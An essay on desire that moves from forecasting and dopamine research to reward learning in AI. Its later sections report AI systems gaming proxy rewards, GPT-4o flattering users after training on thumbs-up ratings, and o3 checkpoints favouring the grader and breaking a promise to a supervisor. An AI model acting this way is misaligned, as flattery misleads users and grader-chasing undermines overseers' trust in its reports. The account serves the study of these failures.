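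The researchers need evidence that the volunteer was drawn to the beds before she felt any relief. If the evidence showed only that a nap makes such people feel better, Wittgenstein could accept it and still deny that they had wanted one.

Choice blindness experiments come closest to this design, because people's first choices show what they preferred before the swap. Their later choices moved towards what they falsely believed they had chosen, which suggests that a mistaken belief about a weak preference can change the preference. Such a belief is less likely to change a need as strong as the need for sleep, so strong needs would be better for studying whether a desire can persist while a person sincerely says she wants something else.

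## Whether getting the wanted thing satisfies

Even if Annie was right that she wanted a ham sandwich, she could still have been wrong about whether eating it would satisfy her. Gilbert and Wilson treat wanting as a prediction of liking, and they think people often get this prediction wrong. In one of their examples, someone orders a cheeseburger, gets one that looks and smells as cheeseburgers always do, and has no interest in eating it.

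Annie was right that she would enjoy the sandwich but wrong that it would settle her. So, unlike the cheeseburger, her sandwich is not a pure case of miswanting. A thing can be as nice as we hoped and still leave us restless, because something else was causing the restlessness.

When people mispredict their feelings, they usually overestimate how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last, which psychologists call the *impact bias*. They rarely mistake the unpleasant for the pleasant. Wilson and Gilbert note, for example, that people don't put on down coats on hot summer days to make themselves comfortable.

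### How predictions go wrong

Sometimes people get what they wanted, but it differs from what they imagined. Wilson and Gilbert describe future dog owners who picture a faithful companion fetching the newspaper, and then get a dog that chews shoes and demands a walk in freezing rain at six in the morning.

People who picture the event correctly may still neglect everything else happening at the time, which psychologists call *focalism*. A football fan who predicts how he will feel after a win thinks about the game, not about the deadline at work or the car that needs fixing. When researchers asked fans to think carefully about what else would occupy their attention, the fans made more moderate predictions.

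People also misjudge how much where they live affects their satisfaction. *Affective forecasting* (Happier Lives Institute, 2022), a review of this research, describes a study of people in California and the American Midwest. Both groups rated their satisfaction with life at about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5, but both expected Californians to score about 0.6 points higher. Californians did like their weather better, but it mattered less to their lives than people assumed when a question had made them think about California.

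People also overlook how quickly they adjust. According to Wilson and Gilbert, a student who gets an unexpected A is overjoyed, but she soon starts explaining the grade to herself, and the better she explains it, the more ordinary it seems. In one of their studies, researchers gave students in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, students were in a better mood if the text on the card made the gift hard to explain. Other students predicted they would be happier with the card that explained the gift.

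After a bad event, people are motivated to explain it in a way that makes them feel better. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, call the processes that do this the "psychological immune system", and say that people leave it out of their predictions because it works mostly without their noticing. In one experiment, people who failed to get a desirable job were less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had rejected them than if a team had, since one person's judgment is easier to dismiss. People who only imagined the rejection did not predict this difference.

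People can want the option that will satisfy them less. Shoppers often pay more at a store that lets them return clothes, but Wilson and Gilbert argue that people are often happier with a sweater they can't return, because they work harder to see the good in it.

### Tenure, an election and student housing

Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be, in general, at various times after winning or failing to win tenure, a permanent post. They also asked people whose cases the university had decided in the previous ten years how happy they were, in general, at present. The scale ran from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

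| Decision and time since | Predicted happiness | Actual happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure granted, up to 5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure refused, up to 5 years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted, 6 to 10 years | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Tenure refused, 6 to 10 years | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of about two and a half points in the first five years. The actual difference was about half a point, small enough to be due to chance. Their predictions for the later years were close to the truth, so they did expect to adjust, but more slowly than people actually do.

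Only seven people who had recently been refused tenure replied, which is too few to show that tenure makes no difference. The study also compares one group's predictions with another group's experience. If the people who most dread refusal work hardest to avoid it, those who are refused may be the people who mind it least.

To avoid this second problem, Gilbert and colleagues followed the same people through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George Bush, had predicted that their happiness would be 4.07 a month after a defeat. They reported 5.33, slightly higher than before the election. Their opinion of Bush had also improved, which they hadn't expected, although he had not yet taken office. But the researchers reached only 25 voters across both sides for the second interview.

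Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert had a better comparison group in their 2003 study of student housing, because the university assigned students to houses at random. Students predicted, on a seven-point scale, how happy they would be overall a year later in a desirable house and in an undesirable one. They expected a large difference, but Wilson and Gilbert report that a year later students in the two kinds of house were almost equally happy. The Happier Lives Institute attributes the error to the students' focus on the buildings, which differed a lot, rather than the social life, which differed much less, although the students said when asked that social life mattered more.

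Much of this evidence concerns events people fear rather than events they want. Across studies of elections, tenure and romance, Gilbert and colleagues found a substantial tendency to overestimate the effects of bad events. On a scale where 0 means no such tendency, its average size was around 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones. In the romance study, single students predicted that their happiness six months into a relationship would be 5.79. Students in relationships reported 5.91 if they had been together for six months or less, and 5.71 if longer. Happier people may find partners more easily, but nothing here suggests that the single students wanted the wrong thing.

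People who expect too much of something good often still benefit from it. The Happier Lives Institute describes kidney patients who predicted that a transplant would raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100. A year after the operation, they put the gain at 15. They wanted the right thing and hoped for too much from it, so it would be odd to call this miswanting. A false fear can also distort a desire, as when someone wants tenure badly because she thinks being refused it would ruin her life.

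### Does the question create the error?

In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine that their candidate has won and then ask, "In general, how happy will you feel?" After the election, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the election. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the first question to be about the win. If so, people predict how happy they will feel about the win but later report how happy they are in general.

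Before the 2008 American presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain to predict their happiness if Obama won. Half predicted how happy they would be in general, and half how happy they would be about the result. The two questions produced almost the same answers. Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 and 7.50 on a nine-point scale, and McCain's supporters 3.01 and 3.06.

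How accurate students' predictions appeared depended on what they were asked after the election. Those asked how happy they were in general seemed to have made the usual mistake of overestimating how much the result would affect them. Obama's supporters had predicted too much happiness by about half a standard deviation, and McCain's had predicted too little by nearly one and a half. But students asked how they felt *about Obama's victory* had predicted well. McCain's supporters felt about as bad as they had expected, and Obama's felt slightly better than expected. The correlation between prediction and experience was 0.89 for these students and 0.30 for the others.

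The researchers then asked another group how they had understood the general question. Depending on the wording of the alternatives, 75% or 81% said they had thought it was about the election. In another study, students who got a lower exam grade than they expected had underestimated their general happiness by 1.94 points on a nine-point scale. Other students first answered a separate question about their feelings towards the grade, which made it clear that the general question was about something else. Their error was only 0.63 points. So the wording seems to account for much, but not all, of the error in this case.

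Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 studies. When researchers asked about general feelings some time after the event, people had overestimated those feelings by an average of 0.80 standard deviations. When they asked after a delay about feelings towards the event itself, the average was 0.37. But few studies had done this, and the margin of error ran from slightly below zero to 0.78, so the true bias could be zero or nearly as large as the bias for general feelings.

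Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in 1998. They said that people who predict badly because they don't realise how seldom they will think about an event are making a real mistake about the future, and that the questionnaire is not at fault. This is right about people who understand the question, but it doesn't cover those who thought they were being asked about something else.

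In their reply to the combined analysis, *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert argue that Levine and colleagues left out many studies that contradict them, classified studies by a faulty scheme, miscoded some, and averaged together conditions meant to produce opposite effects. Levine's group answered that the pattern stayed the same even with the exclusions and recodings Wilson and Gilbert recommended. The criticisms also don't undermine the election and exam experiments, because those experiments varied the question while the event stayed the same.

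Later studies have tended to separate the things a person might be predicting. In research that the Happier Lives Institute reviews, people awaiting an exam grade or an election result overestimated how often they would have feelings about it, but were more accurate about how intense those feelings would be. Americans predicted their feelings about the attacks of 11 September 2001 very accurately up to seven years ahead. People can also underestimate how bad they will feel. In one study, people generally felt better after a breakup than they had expected, but felt worse about it than expected on Valentine's Day.

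The evidence as of 2026 therefore best supports a narrower claim than the one that made the research famous. People predict fairly well how they will feel about a thing when they think about it, but they are worse at predicting how often they will think about it, and so how much it will change an ordinary week. A woman who wants tenure because she would be proud of it will probably feel proud whenever she thinks of it. If she wants it because she believes it will make her a happier person, it probably won't help much.

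She wants tenure in both cases, which fits Wittgenstein's account of desire better than Russell's. In a forecasting study, researchers have to identify what a person wants before they can ask whether getting it pleased them. The researchers couldn't have set up this comparison if the object of a desire were whatever satisfied it.

The voters who came round to Bush are a harder case for Russell than the punch. A man who wanted Richards to win might be uneasy after her defeat until, without noticing, he persuades himself that Bush won't be so bad. His own discomfort started the change, his own mind carried it out, and he felt relief. If we count the change as something he did, it meets the conditions Baumann added to Russell's account to rule out the punch, even though the man had not wanted to come round to Bush.

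### Schopenhauer and the lottery winners

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer would have expected better predictions to bring people little extra satisfaction, contrary to what Gilbert and Wilson's account implies. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he argues that all willing comes from a lack, and that to lack something is to suffer. Getting the thing removes the lack for a while, but another wish soon takes its place, and if none does, boredom follows. He compares satisfaction to alms that keep a beggar alive today so that his misery can continue tomorrow. On this view, a disappointed person is wrong to blame his choice of object, because no object would have satisfied him for long.

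Russell thought that only secondary desires, the ones that begin as mistakes, were vain in this way. He could also accept that every desire comes back. His dog lies down after dinner and is hungry again by evening, but that doesn't show it wanted something other than food. Schopenhauer's claim threatens only a theory on which the object of a desire must end the unrest for good. Such a theory, combined with his pessimism, implies that nobody has ever wanted anything they could get.

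The best-known evidence that getting what one wants may not satisfy is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 people who had won large lottery prizes, 22 who had not, and 29 who had been paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference that chance could explain. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast. The accident victims rated their happiness at 2.96, lower than the other two groups but higher than most people would guess.

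With 22 winners, the researchers could easily have missed a real benefit. They also had no measure of how happy anyone had been beforehand.

In a much larger study published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that large lottery prizes do make people more satisfied with their lives, and that the effect showed no sign of fading over more than a decade. They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, and compared people who had had the same chance of winning but had won different amounts. Luck alone decided the amounts, so the people who won more were otherwise similar to those who won less.

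The effect was small. Each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Satisfaction with personal finances rose more than overall satisfaction and seems to explain much of the lasting gain.

The difference between satisfaction and happiness resembles the one Levine and colleagues found. A winner has to take stock of her life to say how satisfied she is with it, and she may well think of the money, but she needn't think of it to say how happy she has been feeling. The prize can remain a good thing in her life without making her feel happier most of the time.

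Schopenhauer could rightly reply that the survey didn't measure whether the winners' restlessness had ended, and they surely went on wanting things. But he also thought that this endless wanting made life miserable, and here the evidence is against him. People who adjust to an event don't generally return to misery. Even professors who had been refused tenure in the past five years averaged 4.71 on a scale whose midpoint is 4. In another study that the Happier Lives Institute describes, patients on kidney dialysis rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, almost the same as healthy people, at 0.8. The healthy people had guessed that their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients.

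He might distrust such ratings and say that people deceive themselves about how they feel. But wanting doesn't always seem unpleasant. Annie enjoyed the thought of her sandwich on the way to the shop, and someone looking forward to a holiday doesn't suffer from not having it yet.

People also don't adjust equally to everything. The Happier Lives Institute reports that some disabilities lower wellbeing for years, and that people adapt less to depression, partly because it is so often on their minds. So the evidence supports a rule, with plenty of exceptions, that people feel an event less as they attend to it less, but not a general law that the effects of every gain and loss fade.

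### Liking without wanting

Forecasting studies rely on what people say about their feelings. Neuroscientists have separated wanting from pleasure more directly, mostly in rats. In the 1980s, many neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of food and drugs, but Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson came to doubt it.

Researchers measured pleasure in rats, which can't describe it, by watching their faces. A rat rhythmically sticks out its tongue and licks its lips when it tastes something sweet, and gapes and shakes its head when it tastes something bitter. Human babies react similarly. Berridge and Robinson call the positive reaction "liking", in quotation marks, because it may occur without conscious enjoyment.

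In 1989, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in part of the rats' brains. The rats stopped eating the food around them and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats showed as many signs of pleasure as before. In later work, such rats could also learn to dislike a sweet taste followed by illness. In 2003, Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mice with unusually high levels of dopamine. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions than normal mice, but they showed no more pleasure when they tasted it.

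Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards rewards and the cues that go with them, but not liking. The starving rats made no move to get food, though it would have given them both pleasure and relief. This is a problem for any theory on which a creature desires whatever would give it pleasure or relief. Russell's definition fits the rats' behaviour better, because it requires a run of activity for there to be a desire. But losing dopamine also makes it hard to move, as in Parkinson's disease, so the rats may have wanted food and been unable to act on that desire.

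### Wanting what has only ever disgusted

Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, avoided this difficulty in a 2013 experiment on rats with normal brains. When a metal lever slid out of the wall, a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea went into the rat's mouth. The rats hated it and soon learned to shrink away from the lever. They eagerly approached a different lever that signaled sugar.

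The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt for the first time. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it much as they did the sugar lever, though no salt came during the test. They were drawn to the lever before they had ever tasted salt in a state in which they could enjoy it.

If wanting is a prediction of liking, the rats can't have based that prediction on memories of liking salt, because they had only ever found it disgusting. But they did want something they would have liked, since rats that lack salt show pleasure at even a very salty taste. The experiment is therefore little evidence against Russell's view that the object of a desire is whatever *would* end the unrest, whether or not the animal has met it before. It is stronger evidence against the theory that a desire is a record of past rewards.

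A 2020 experiment by Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge is harder for Russell's view to explain. They put rats in a cage with a metal rod that gave a painful shock when touched. Ordinary rats touched it once or twice and then kept away. In other rats, the researchers used laser light to activate the central amygdala, a part of the brain, whenever the rat came near or touched the rod. These rats returned to the rod again and again, shocking themselves each time, and also worked to get a cue they had learned to associate with the rod.

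Other results make it less likely that the rats put up with the shocks because the stimulation felt good. Pairing the same stimulation with a harmless object did not make rats seek that object out, and when rats couldn't avoid the shocks, the stimulation made them more fearful. It seems to have strengthened whatever meaning the situation already had, and near the rod it somehow made pain attractive.

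The shocks didn't quiet these rats. On Russell's account, what they wanted was whatever would have ended their activity, which was probably turning off the laser. But the rats were drawn to the rod and knew nothing of the laser. A defender could deny that they wanted the rod and call their behaviour a compulsion, as Arpaly and Schroeder might say of the man who turns on radios. But we would then have to decide which urges are real desires by asking whether they lead to satisfaction, when the dispute is about whether desires must do so.

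In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers explains desire by pleasure instead. He thinks that desiring an outcome means representing it with some pleasure built into the representation. On his view, desires also include an automatic urge to move, but this affects a decision only indirectly, for example because resisting it is unpleasant. He could say that the rats had the urge but no pleasant expectation. That would be more convincing if they had lunged at the rod only when it was in front of them. Working for a cue looks more like pursuing a goal, although we can't tell from their behaviour whether the thought of the rod had become pleasant.

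### Two accounts of addiction

Since 1993, Terry Robinson and Berridge have argued that addiction develops when wanting grows without a matching growth in liking. Repeated doses of a drug can make the dopamine system over-reactive to the drug and to things associated with it, such as a street corner or a lighter. This *sensitisation* can last for years, long after withdrawal has passed. It would explain why someone who has been clean for months, and remembers that the drug was no longer much fun, can relapse when he meets an old friend who uses it.

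Some evidence from people supports them. Patients with Parkinson's disease who take medicines that imitate dopamine sometimes start to gamble or shop compulsively, and often stop when their doctors reduce the dose. In experiments by Marco Leyton and colleagues, lowering people's dopamine reduced their craving for cocaine but not the high they reported. But researchers have shown sensitisation itself more clearly in animals than in human addicts, and many drug users say they still enjoy the drug.

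Other scientists think that dopamine mainly signals prediction errors, and there is good evidence that it can cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues gave rats a reward that the rats already fully expected and would normally have learned nothing from. When the researchers activated dopamine cells at the moment of the reward, the rats learned about a new cue anyway, as though the reward had surprised them.

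In 2004 David Redish used this idea to explain addiction. A disappointing cake lowers the expectation of the next one, because the error is negative. Redish supposed that a drug such as cocaine raises dopamine directly, so the brain always registers a positive error, however much reward it expected. If the drug adds an error of at least 2 each time and the learning rate is 0.2, then

new expectation ≥ old expectation + 0.2 × 2.

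The expectation rises by 0.4 or more with every dose and never levels off. This could drive an addict to take a drug he barely enjoys, even without a separate system for wanting.

Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested a prediction of Redish's model in 2007. If a rat has already learned that a tone predicts cocaine, it should normally learn little about a light added to the tone, because the cocaine is no longer a surprise. But if cocaine always produces a surprise signal, as the model holds, the rat should learn about the light as well. The rats learned little about the light, so the model seems to be wrong, at least in its simplest form.

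The salt experiment is also hard to explain with a simple prediction account. If the brain stored only a single value for each cue, the salt lever's value would have been negative, and the animal would have had to taste salt again to revise it. In 2014 Peter Dayan, who helped to develop the prediction theory, and Berridge proposed that the brain can also store *what* a cue predicts and work out the cue's value from the body's present needs. Dopamine could then both help an animal learn about rewards and motivate it to seek them, and much of the disagreement would be about how far each role explains a particular case.

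If the prediction account is right, the addict's reward system overestimates the drug's reward, as a person who miswants would, even though the addict himself knows better. If Berridge and Robinson are right, neither he nor his reward system need be making a false prediction. Being drawn to the drug is not a prediction of pleasure, so he would be right to say "I want it, but it won't satisfy me."

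Berridge and Robinson distinguish this kind of wanting from a considered desire, such as the addict's desire to give up. Their experiments don't show what Annie meant when she told her colleague that she wanted ham. But both accounts imply that the addict craves the drug, even if taking it doesn't leave him content. A medicine that stopped the craving altogether would end his restlessness far better than another dose, but he has been craving the drug, even if he also wants the medicine.

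## Learned reward signals that miss what their designers intended

No formula identifies good answers, so a company training a chatbot has to rely on people's judgement. It shows them two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Engineers use many such choices to train a second program, the *reward model*, which gives higher scores to the kinds of answer people preferred. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The procedure usually also penalises the chatbot for straying too far from how it wrote before. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that developers can then collect more judgements, improve the reward model and train the chatbot again. Developers call this whole process *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

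The reward model's scores are a *proxy reward*, a signal that stands in for what the designers want. Training with a proxy can fail in two ways. Suppose a man gives his dog a biscuit whenever it stops barking, and the dog learns to bark so that it can stop. The man has rewarded the wrong thing and needs a better rule for handing out biscuits. Now suppose a woman gives her dog a biscuit only when it sits on its mat, which is exactly what she wants, but the mat is always beside the stove and the dog learns to sit by the stove. Her rule is fine, but she should have moved the mat around.

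### Choosing a means to an end

People choose some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to, and a reward model can easily confuse the two. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables. Economists who infer preferences from purchases face the same ambiguity.

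Marklund and colleagues distinguish the *reward* of a situation, which is how good it is to be there now, from its *value*, which also counts what is likely to follow. Sitting in a dentist's chair has a low reward, but it can have a high value for someone with toothache. If people choose by value and the learning program treats their choices as evidence of reward, it will wrongly assign a high reward to sitting in the chair.

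To show how much harm this can do, they describe an agent that moves between three states. At each step it can choose to move or stay:

| State | True reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the means with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| The means | −1 | Reaches the end | Remains |
| The end | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

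The designers want the highest average reward per step. Take M = 20 and ε = 0.01, so that an agent trying to leave the common state succeeds once in 100 attempts. A full round then takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns −1 + 20 = 19, which gives

19 / 102 ≈ 0.19 per step.

This is the best the agent can do. Staying in the common state forever earns 0, and staying at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

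Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1, while the end still has a reward of 20. Under the proxy, an agent gets 21 for a full round of 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but it gets 1 per step if it stops at the means. So an agent that maximises the proxy stops there, and gets −1 per step under the reward its designers intended.

The mistake in the proxy could be smaller still. If the means gives a reward of x, stopping there beats going round whenever x is greater than (x + 20)/102, which means x is above about 0.2. A reward for the means just over a hundredth as large as the reward for the end is therefore enough. The agent is looking far enough ahead to take into account the long wait for its next chance after it reaches the end.

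### Where the wrong reward comes from

In the usual method, people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour. The learning program is built on the assumption that they prefer the clip in which the agent earns more reward. But a sensible person also considers where each clip leaves the agent. If one clip ends at the means and the other in the common state, she will prefer the first, because the agent is about to reach something good.

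We can calculate how much better that position is. From the means, the agent loses 1, gains 20 and is back in the common state two steps later. During two ordinary steps it would have earned about 0.19 each, so being at the means is worth

−1 + 20 − (2 × 0.19) ≈ 18.6

more than being in the common state. By the same reasoning, being at the end is worth about 19.8 more. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way between single moves from the same starting point, and the program has unlimited data, the rewards it learns will differ from each other by exactly these amounts. It will therefore treat the means as almost as good as the end. An agent trained on those rewards would stop at the means, and would do so even if M were as low as 1.02.

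Longer clips help, because they show more of the reward as it arrives. The program then learns a mixture of reward and value. But a small share of value can be enough. If the mixture is 93% reward and 7% value, the means gets

(0.93 × −1) + (0.07 × 18.6) ≈ 0.37 per step,

compared with about 0.20 for going round. At 6% the agent would still go round, so with these numbers the tipping point lies between the two.

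The proof covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best outcomes are hard to repeat and some unrewarding step towards them is easy to repeat, but they leave a general theorem for later. They also say that real reward models are unlikely to mix reward and value in such neat proportions. Real data is limited too, and people will choose an option that is better by 18.6 practically every time, so their choices show the order of the states much more clearly than the distances between them. The agent would still go wrong, though, because even a small positive reward for the means is enough to mislead it.

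The people in this example are not wrong about what they want. Like Alice eating her vegetables, they choose a good means and know that it is only a means. The error occurs because the program treats their choice as something other than a choice of means.

### Stuck on the ladder

In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people. In one game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. Marklund and colleagues report that the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect the learned reward for being on the ladder indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended both the game and the reward.

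In Private Eye, the agent was supposed to jump up to a window and catch a suspect. Instead it walked left and right beneath the window. Sometimes it did jump and missed him, which suggests that the reward model also rewarded nearly catching a suspect. Marklund and colleagues treat that as a separate fault, because a near miss isn't a step toward anything.

Designers who write rewards by hand have made the same mistake. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a boat-racing agent that received points for hitting targets along the course. It kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the lap. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for getting closer to its goal, and it learned to ride around the goal forever.

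Andrew Ng and colleagues published a remedy for hand-written rewards in 1999. Roughly, the cyclist loses as much reward by moving away from the goal as it gains by moving towards it, so it gains no reward overall by riding in a circle. But the designer has to know which part of the reward is for progress and which is for arriving. When a program learns a reward from people's choices, the two parts are already mixed together.

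Direct praise or criticism from people creates a related problem. Mark Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that such feedback often reflects how good an action is compared with the best one available, and that an agent which treats it as ordinary reward can linger where there is nothing to gain. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues later noted that a precise measure of this comparison would lead to the right behaviour, but in their experiments, agents that learned only an approximation of it did poorly.

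Marklund and colleagues worry that the same thing could happen outside games. Therapists treating obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on transcripts of good therapy could learn to reward the one-minute successes. An AI therapist could then collect that reward repeatedly by never asking for two minutes, while a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward. The example is hypothetical, and they expect any decent provider to notice the problem and fix it, but they worry that the repaired therapist would then get stuck on some other step.

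### Goals and errors can explain the same behaviour

The assistant can't work out what Alice wants just by watching her for longer. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behavior alone is not enough, even if the observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation.

They divided the explanation of behaviour into two parts. The *reward function* R says what the person wants, and the *planner* p says how she gets from what she wants to what she does, including any mistakes she makes on the way. Her behaviour, written π, is the result of both:

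π = p(R).

The observer sees only the behaviour π and has to work out the planner p and the goal R. But for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would lead from that goal to that behaviour. When Annie buys a ham sandwich, she may want rest and mistake her tiredness for hunger, she may want ham and make no mistake, or she may want to stay restless and act effectively to that end. If a goal and a planner account for what she does, so do the opposite goal and a planner that works against whatever goal it is given.

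Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't help here. The explanation that Annie is perfectly rational and that her only goal is to do exactly what she does is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour. The true explanation, with her tiredness, her liking for ham and her habit of confusing the two, is probably much longer, so a rule that favours short explanations would tend to reject it.

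The result generalizes the difficulty in Kőszegi and Rabin's coin bets, where we had to assume that the woman had no special love of tails. We can still sometimes tell what people want. When a chess player groans after moving his queen, we know that he has made a mistake and would rather win. But the groan is evidence of a mistake only if we assume that groans express regret. People share many such assumptions and apply them without noticing, while the designers of a learning program have to put them in. Marklund and colleagues show what can happen when one of these assumptions is wrong.

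### Clicks and thumbs

Social media companies learn from choices that are easier to collect, namely what users click on, share and reply to. In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested how well this works. They collected the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for several hundred users and the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed, then asked the users about both sets.

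The algorithm ranked posts largely by how likely people were to engage with them, and it showed more posts that were angry or hostile to political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its selection of political posts. Ranking posts instead by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, though it may also have shown users more posts that agreed with their existing views.

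Engagement with the angry posts doesn't show that users wanted them, although an economist who relied strictly on revealed preference might say it does. People also reply to posts that annoy them, and they may read posts they had meant to avoid, much as people in the Amsterdam experiment took chocolate after planning to eat fruit. The study's questions don't fully settle what users wanted either, since people may prefer to say that they want calm and reasonable politics.

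In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users absurdly. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry forum post, attributes the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

OpenAI gave a more complicated explanation that May, saying the update had combined several changes that each looked useful, including a new reward signal based on those thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a trial group of users seemed to like it. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company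 released the update.

A user who presses thumbs-up on a flattering reply may be accurately reporting that he enjoyed it. But if he asked whether to leave his job, he also wants good advice, and he can't judge that for another year. His rating records only what he can tell at the time. Here the ordinary human weakness of judging a thing by how pleasant it is now entered the training signal, and the model repeated it in conversations with millions of people.

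Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that a slightly wrong proxy becomes more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more capable. They compare a robot that moves at random with a superintelligent one that has an arbitrary goal. The random robot falls over and lies there, while the superintelligent one may rearrange the world to suit its goal, and most rearrangements would be terrible for us. They prove that, under certain conditions, designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information to make the proxy safe.

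The proof assumes that nearly all outcomes a very capable system might bring about are close to worthless, which is plausible but hard to check. Marklund and colleagues admit that most known examples of agents exploiting a faulty reward are harmless. They also find that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount would avoid the catastrophe and still produce something useful.

### The coin at the end of the level

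In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a video-game agent that went wrong even though its designers had rewarded the right thing. In the game, CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, and the agent received a reward for touching the coin. But in training the coin was always at the far right, beside the wall that ends the level.

The agent learned to play very well. When the researchers then put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran straight past it to the wall, though it still dodged the monsters and jumped the pits. The researchers called this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. When they moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

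Until somebody moved the coin, an agent that ran to the wall earned exactly as much reward as one that went for the coin. Even a perfect reward signal therefore couldn't have favoured the right agent during training, and an observer would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The example supports the AI researcher Alex Turner's 2022 claim that it is a mistake to think of reward as what a trained system seeks (also discussed in *two notions of a goal*). Reward changes the system by strengthening whatever led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and head for the bin. It doesn't follow that the robot cares about reward, or has any notion of it. By Turner's test, a system seeks reward only if it would reliably choose the reward over the task if it could have only one. The CoinRun agent presumably had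 no concept of reward.

A language model is different because it has read about reward before this stage of training begins. Turner has since acknowledged that he overlooked this. If a model already has thoughts such as "the grader will probably check this", training can strengthen them like any others.

### Do language models look for reward?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions the CoinRun agent as a famous case of the right outputs for the wrong reasons. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether language models come to follow the *grader*, the automated process that scores their work. This is hard to tell from behavior, because a model that follows the grader acts just like one that follows its designers whenever the grader rewards what the designers want.

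They therefore changed what models believed about the grader by training them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbook pages. Telling a model directly would have worked less well, since it might have disbelieved the statement or realised that it was a test. One copy of the model read documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses more single quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the leadership's.

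The test works only if the two authorities disagree. In earlier trials, the researchers changed only one authority's preference, and models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model that wrote code to suit the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users.

Before using the method on models whose aims they didn't know, the researchers tested it on three models they had trained to please, respectively, the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect that its training hadn't been effective enough.

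They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly, though the increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. Their preferences among the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

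Another test involved a promise, which matters more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found it couldn't finish the job without the tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
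| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

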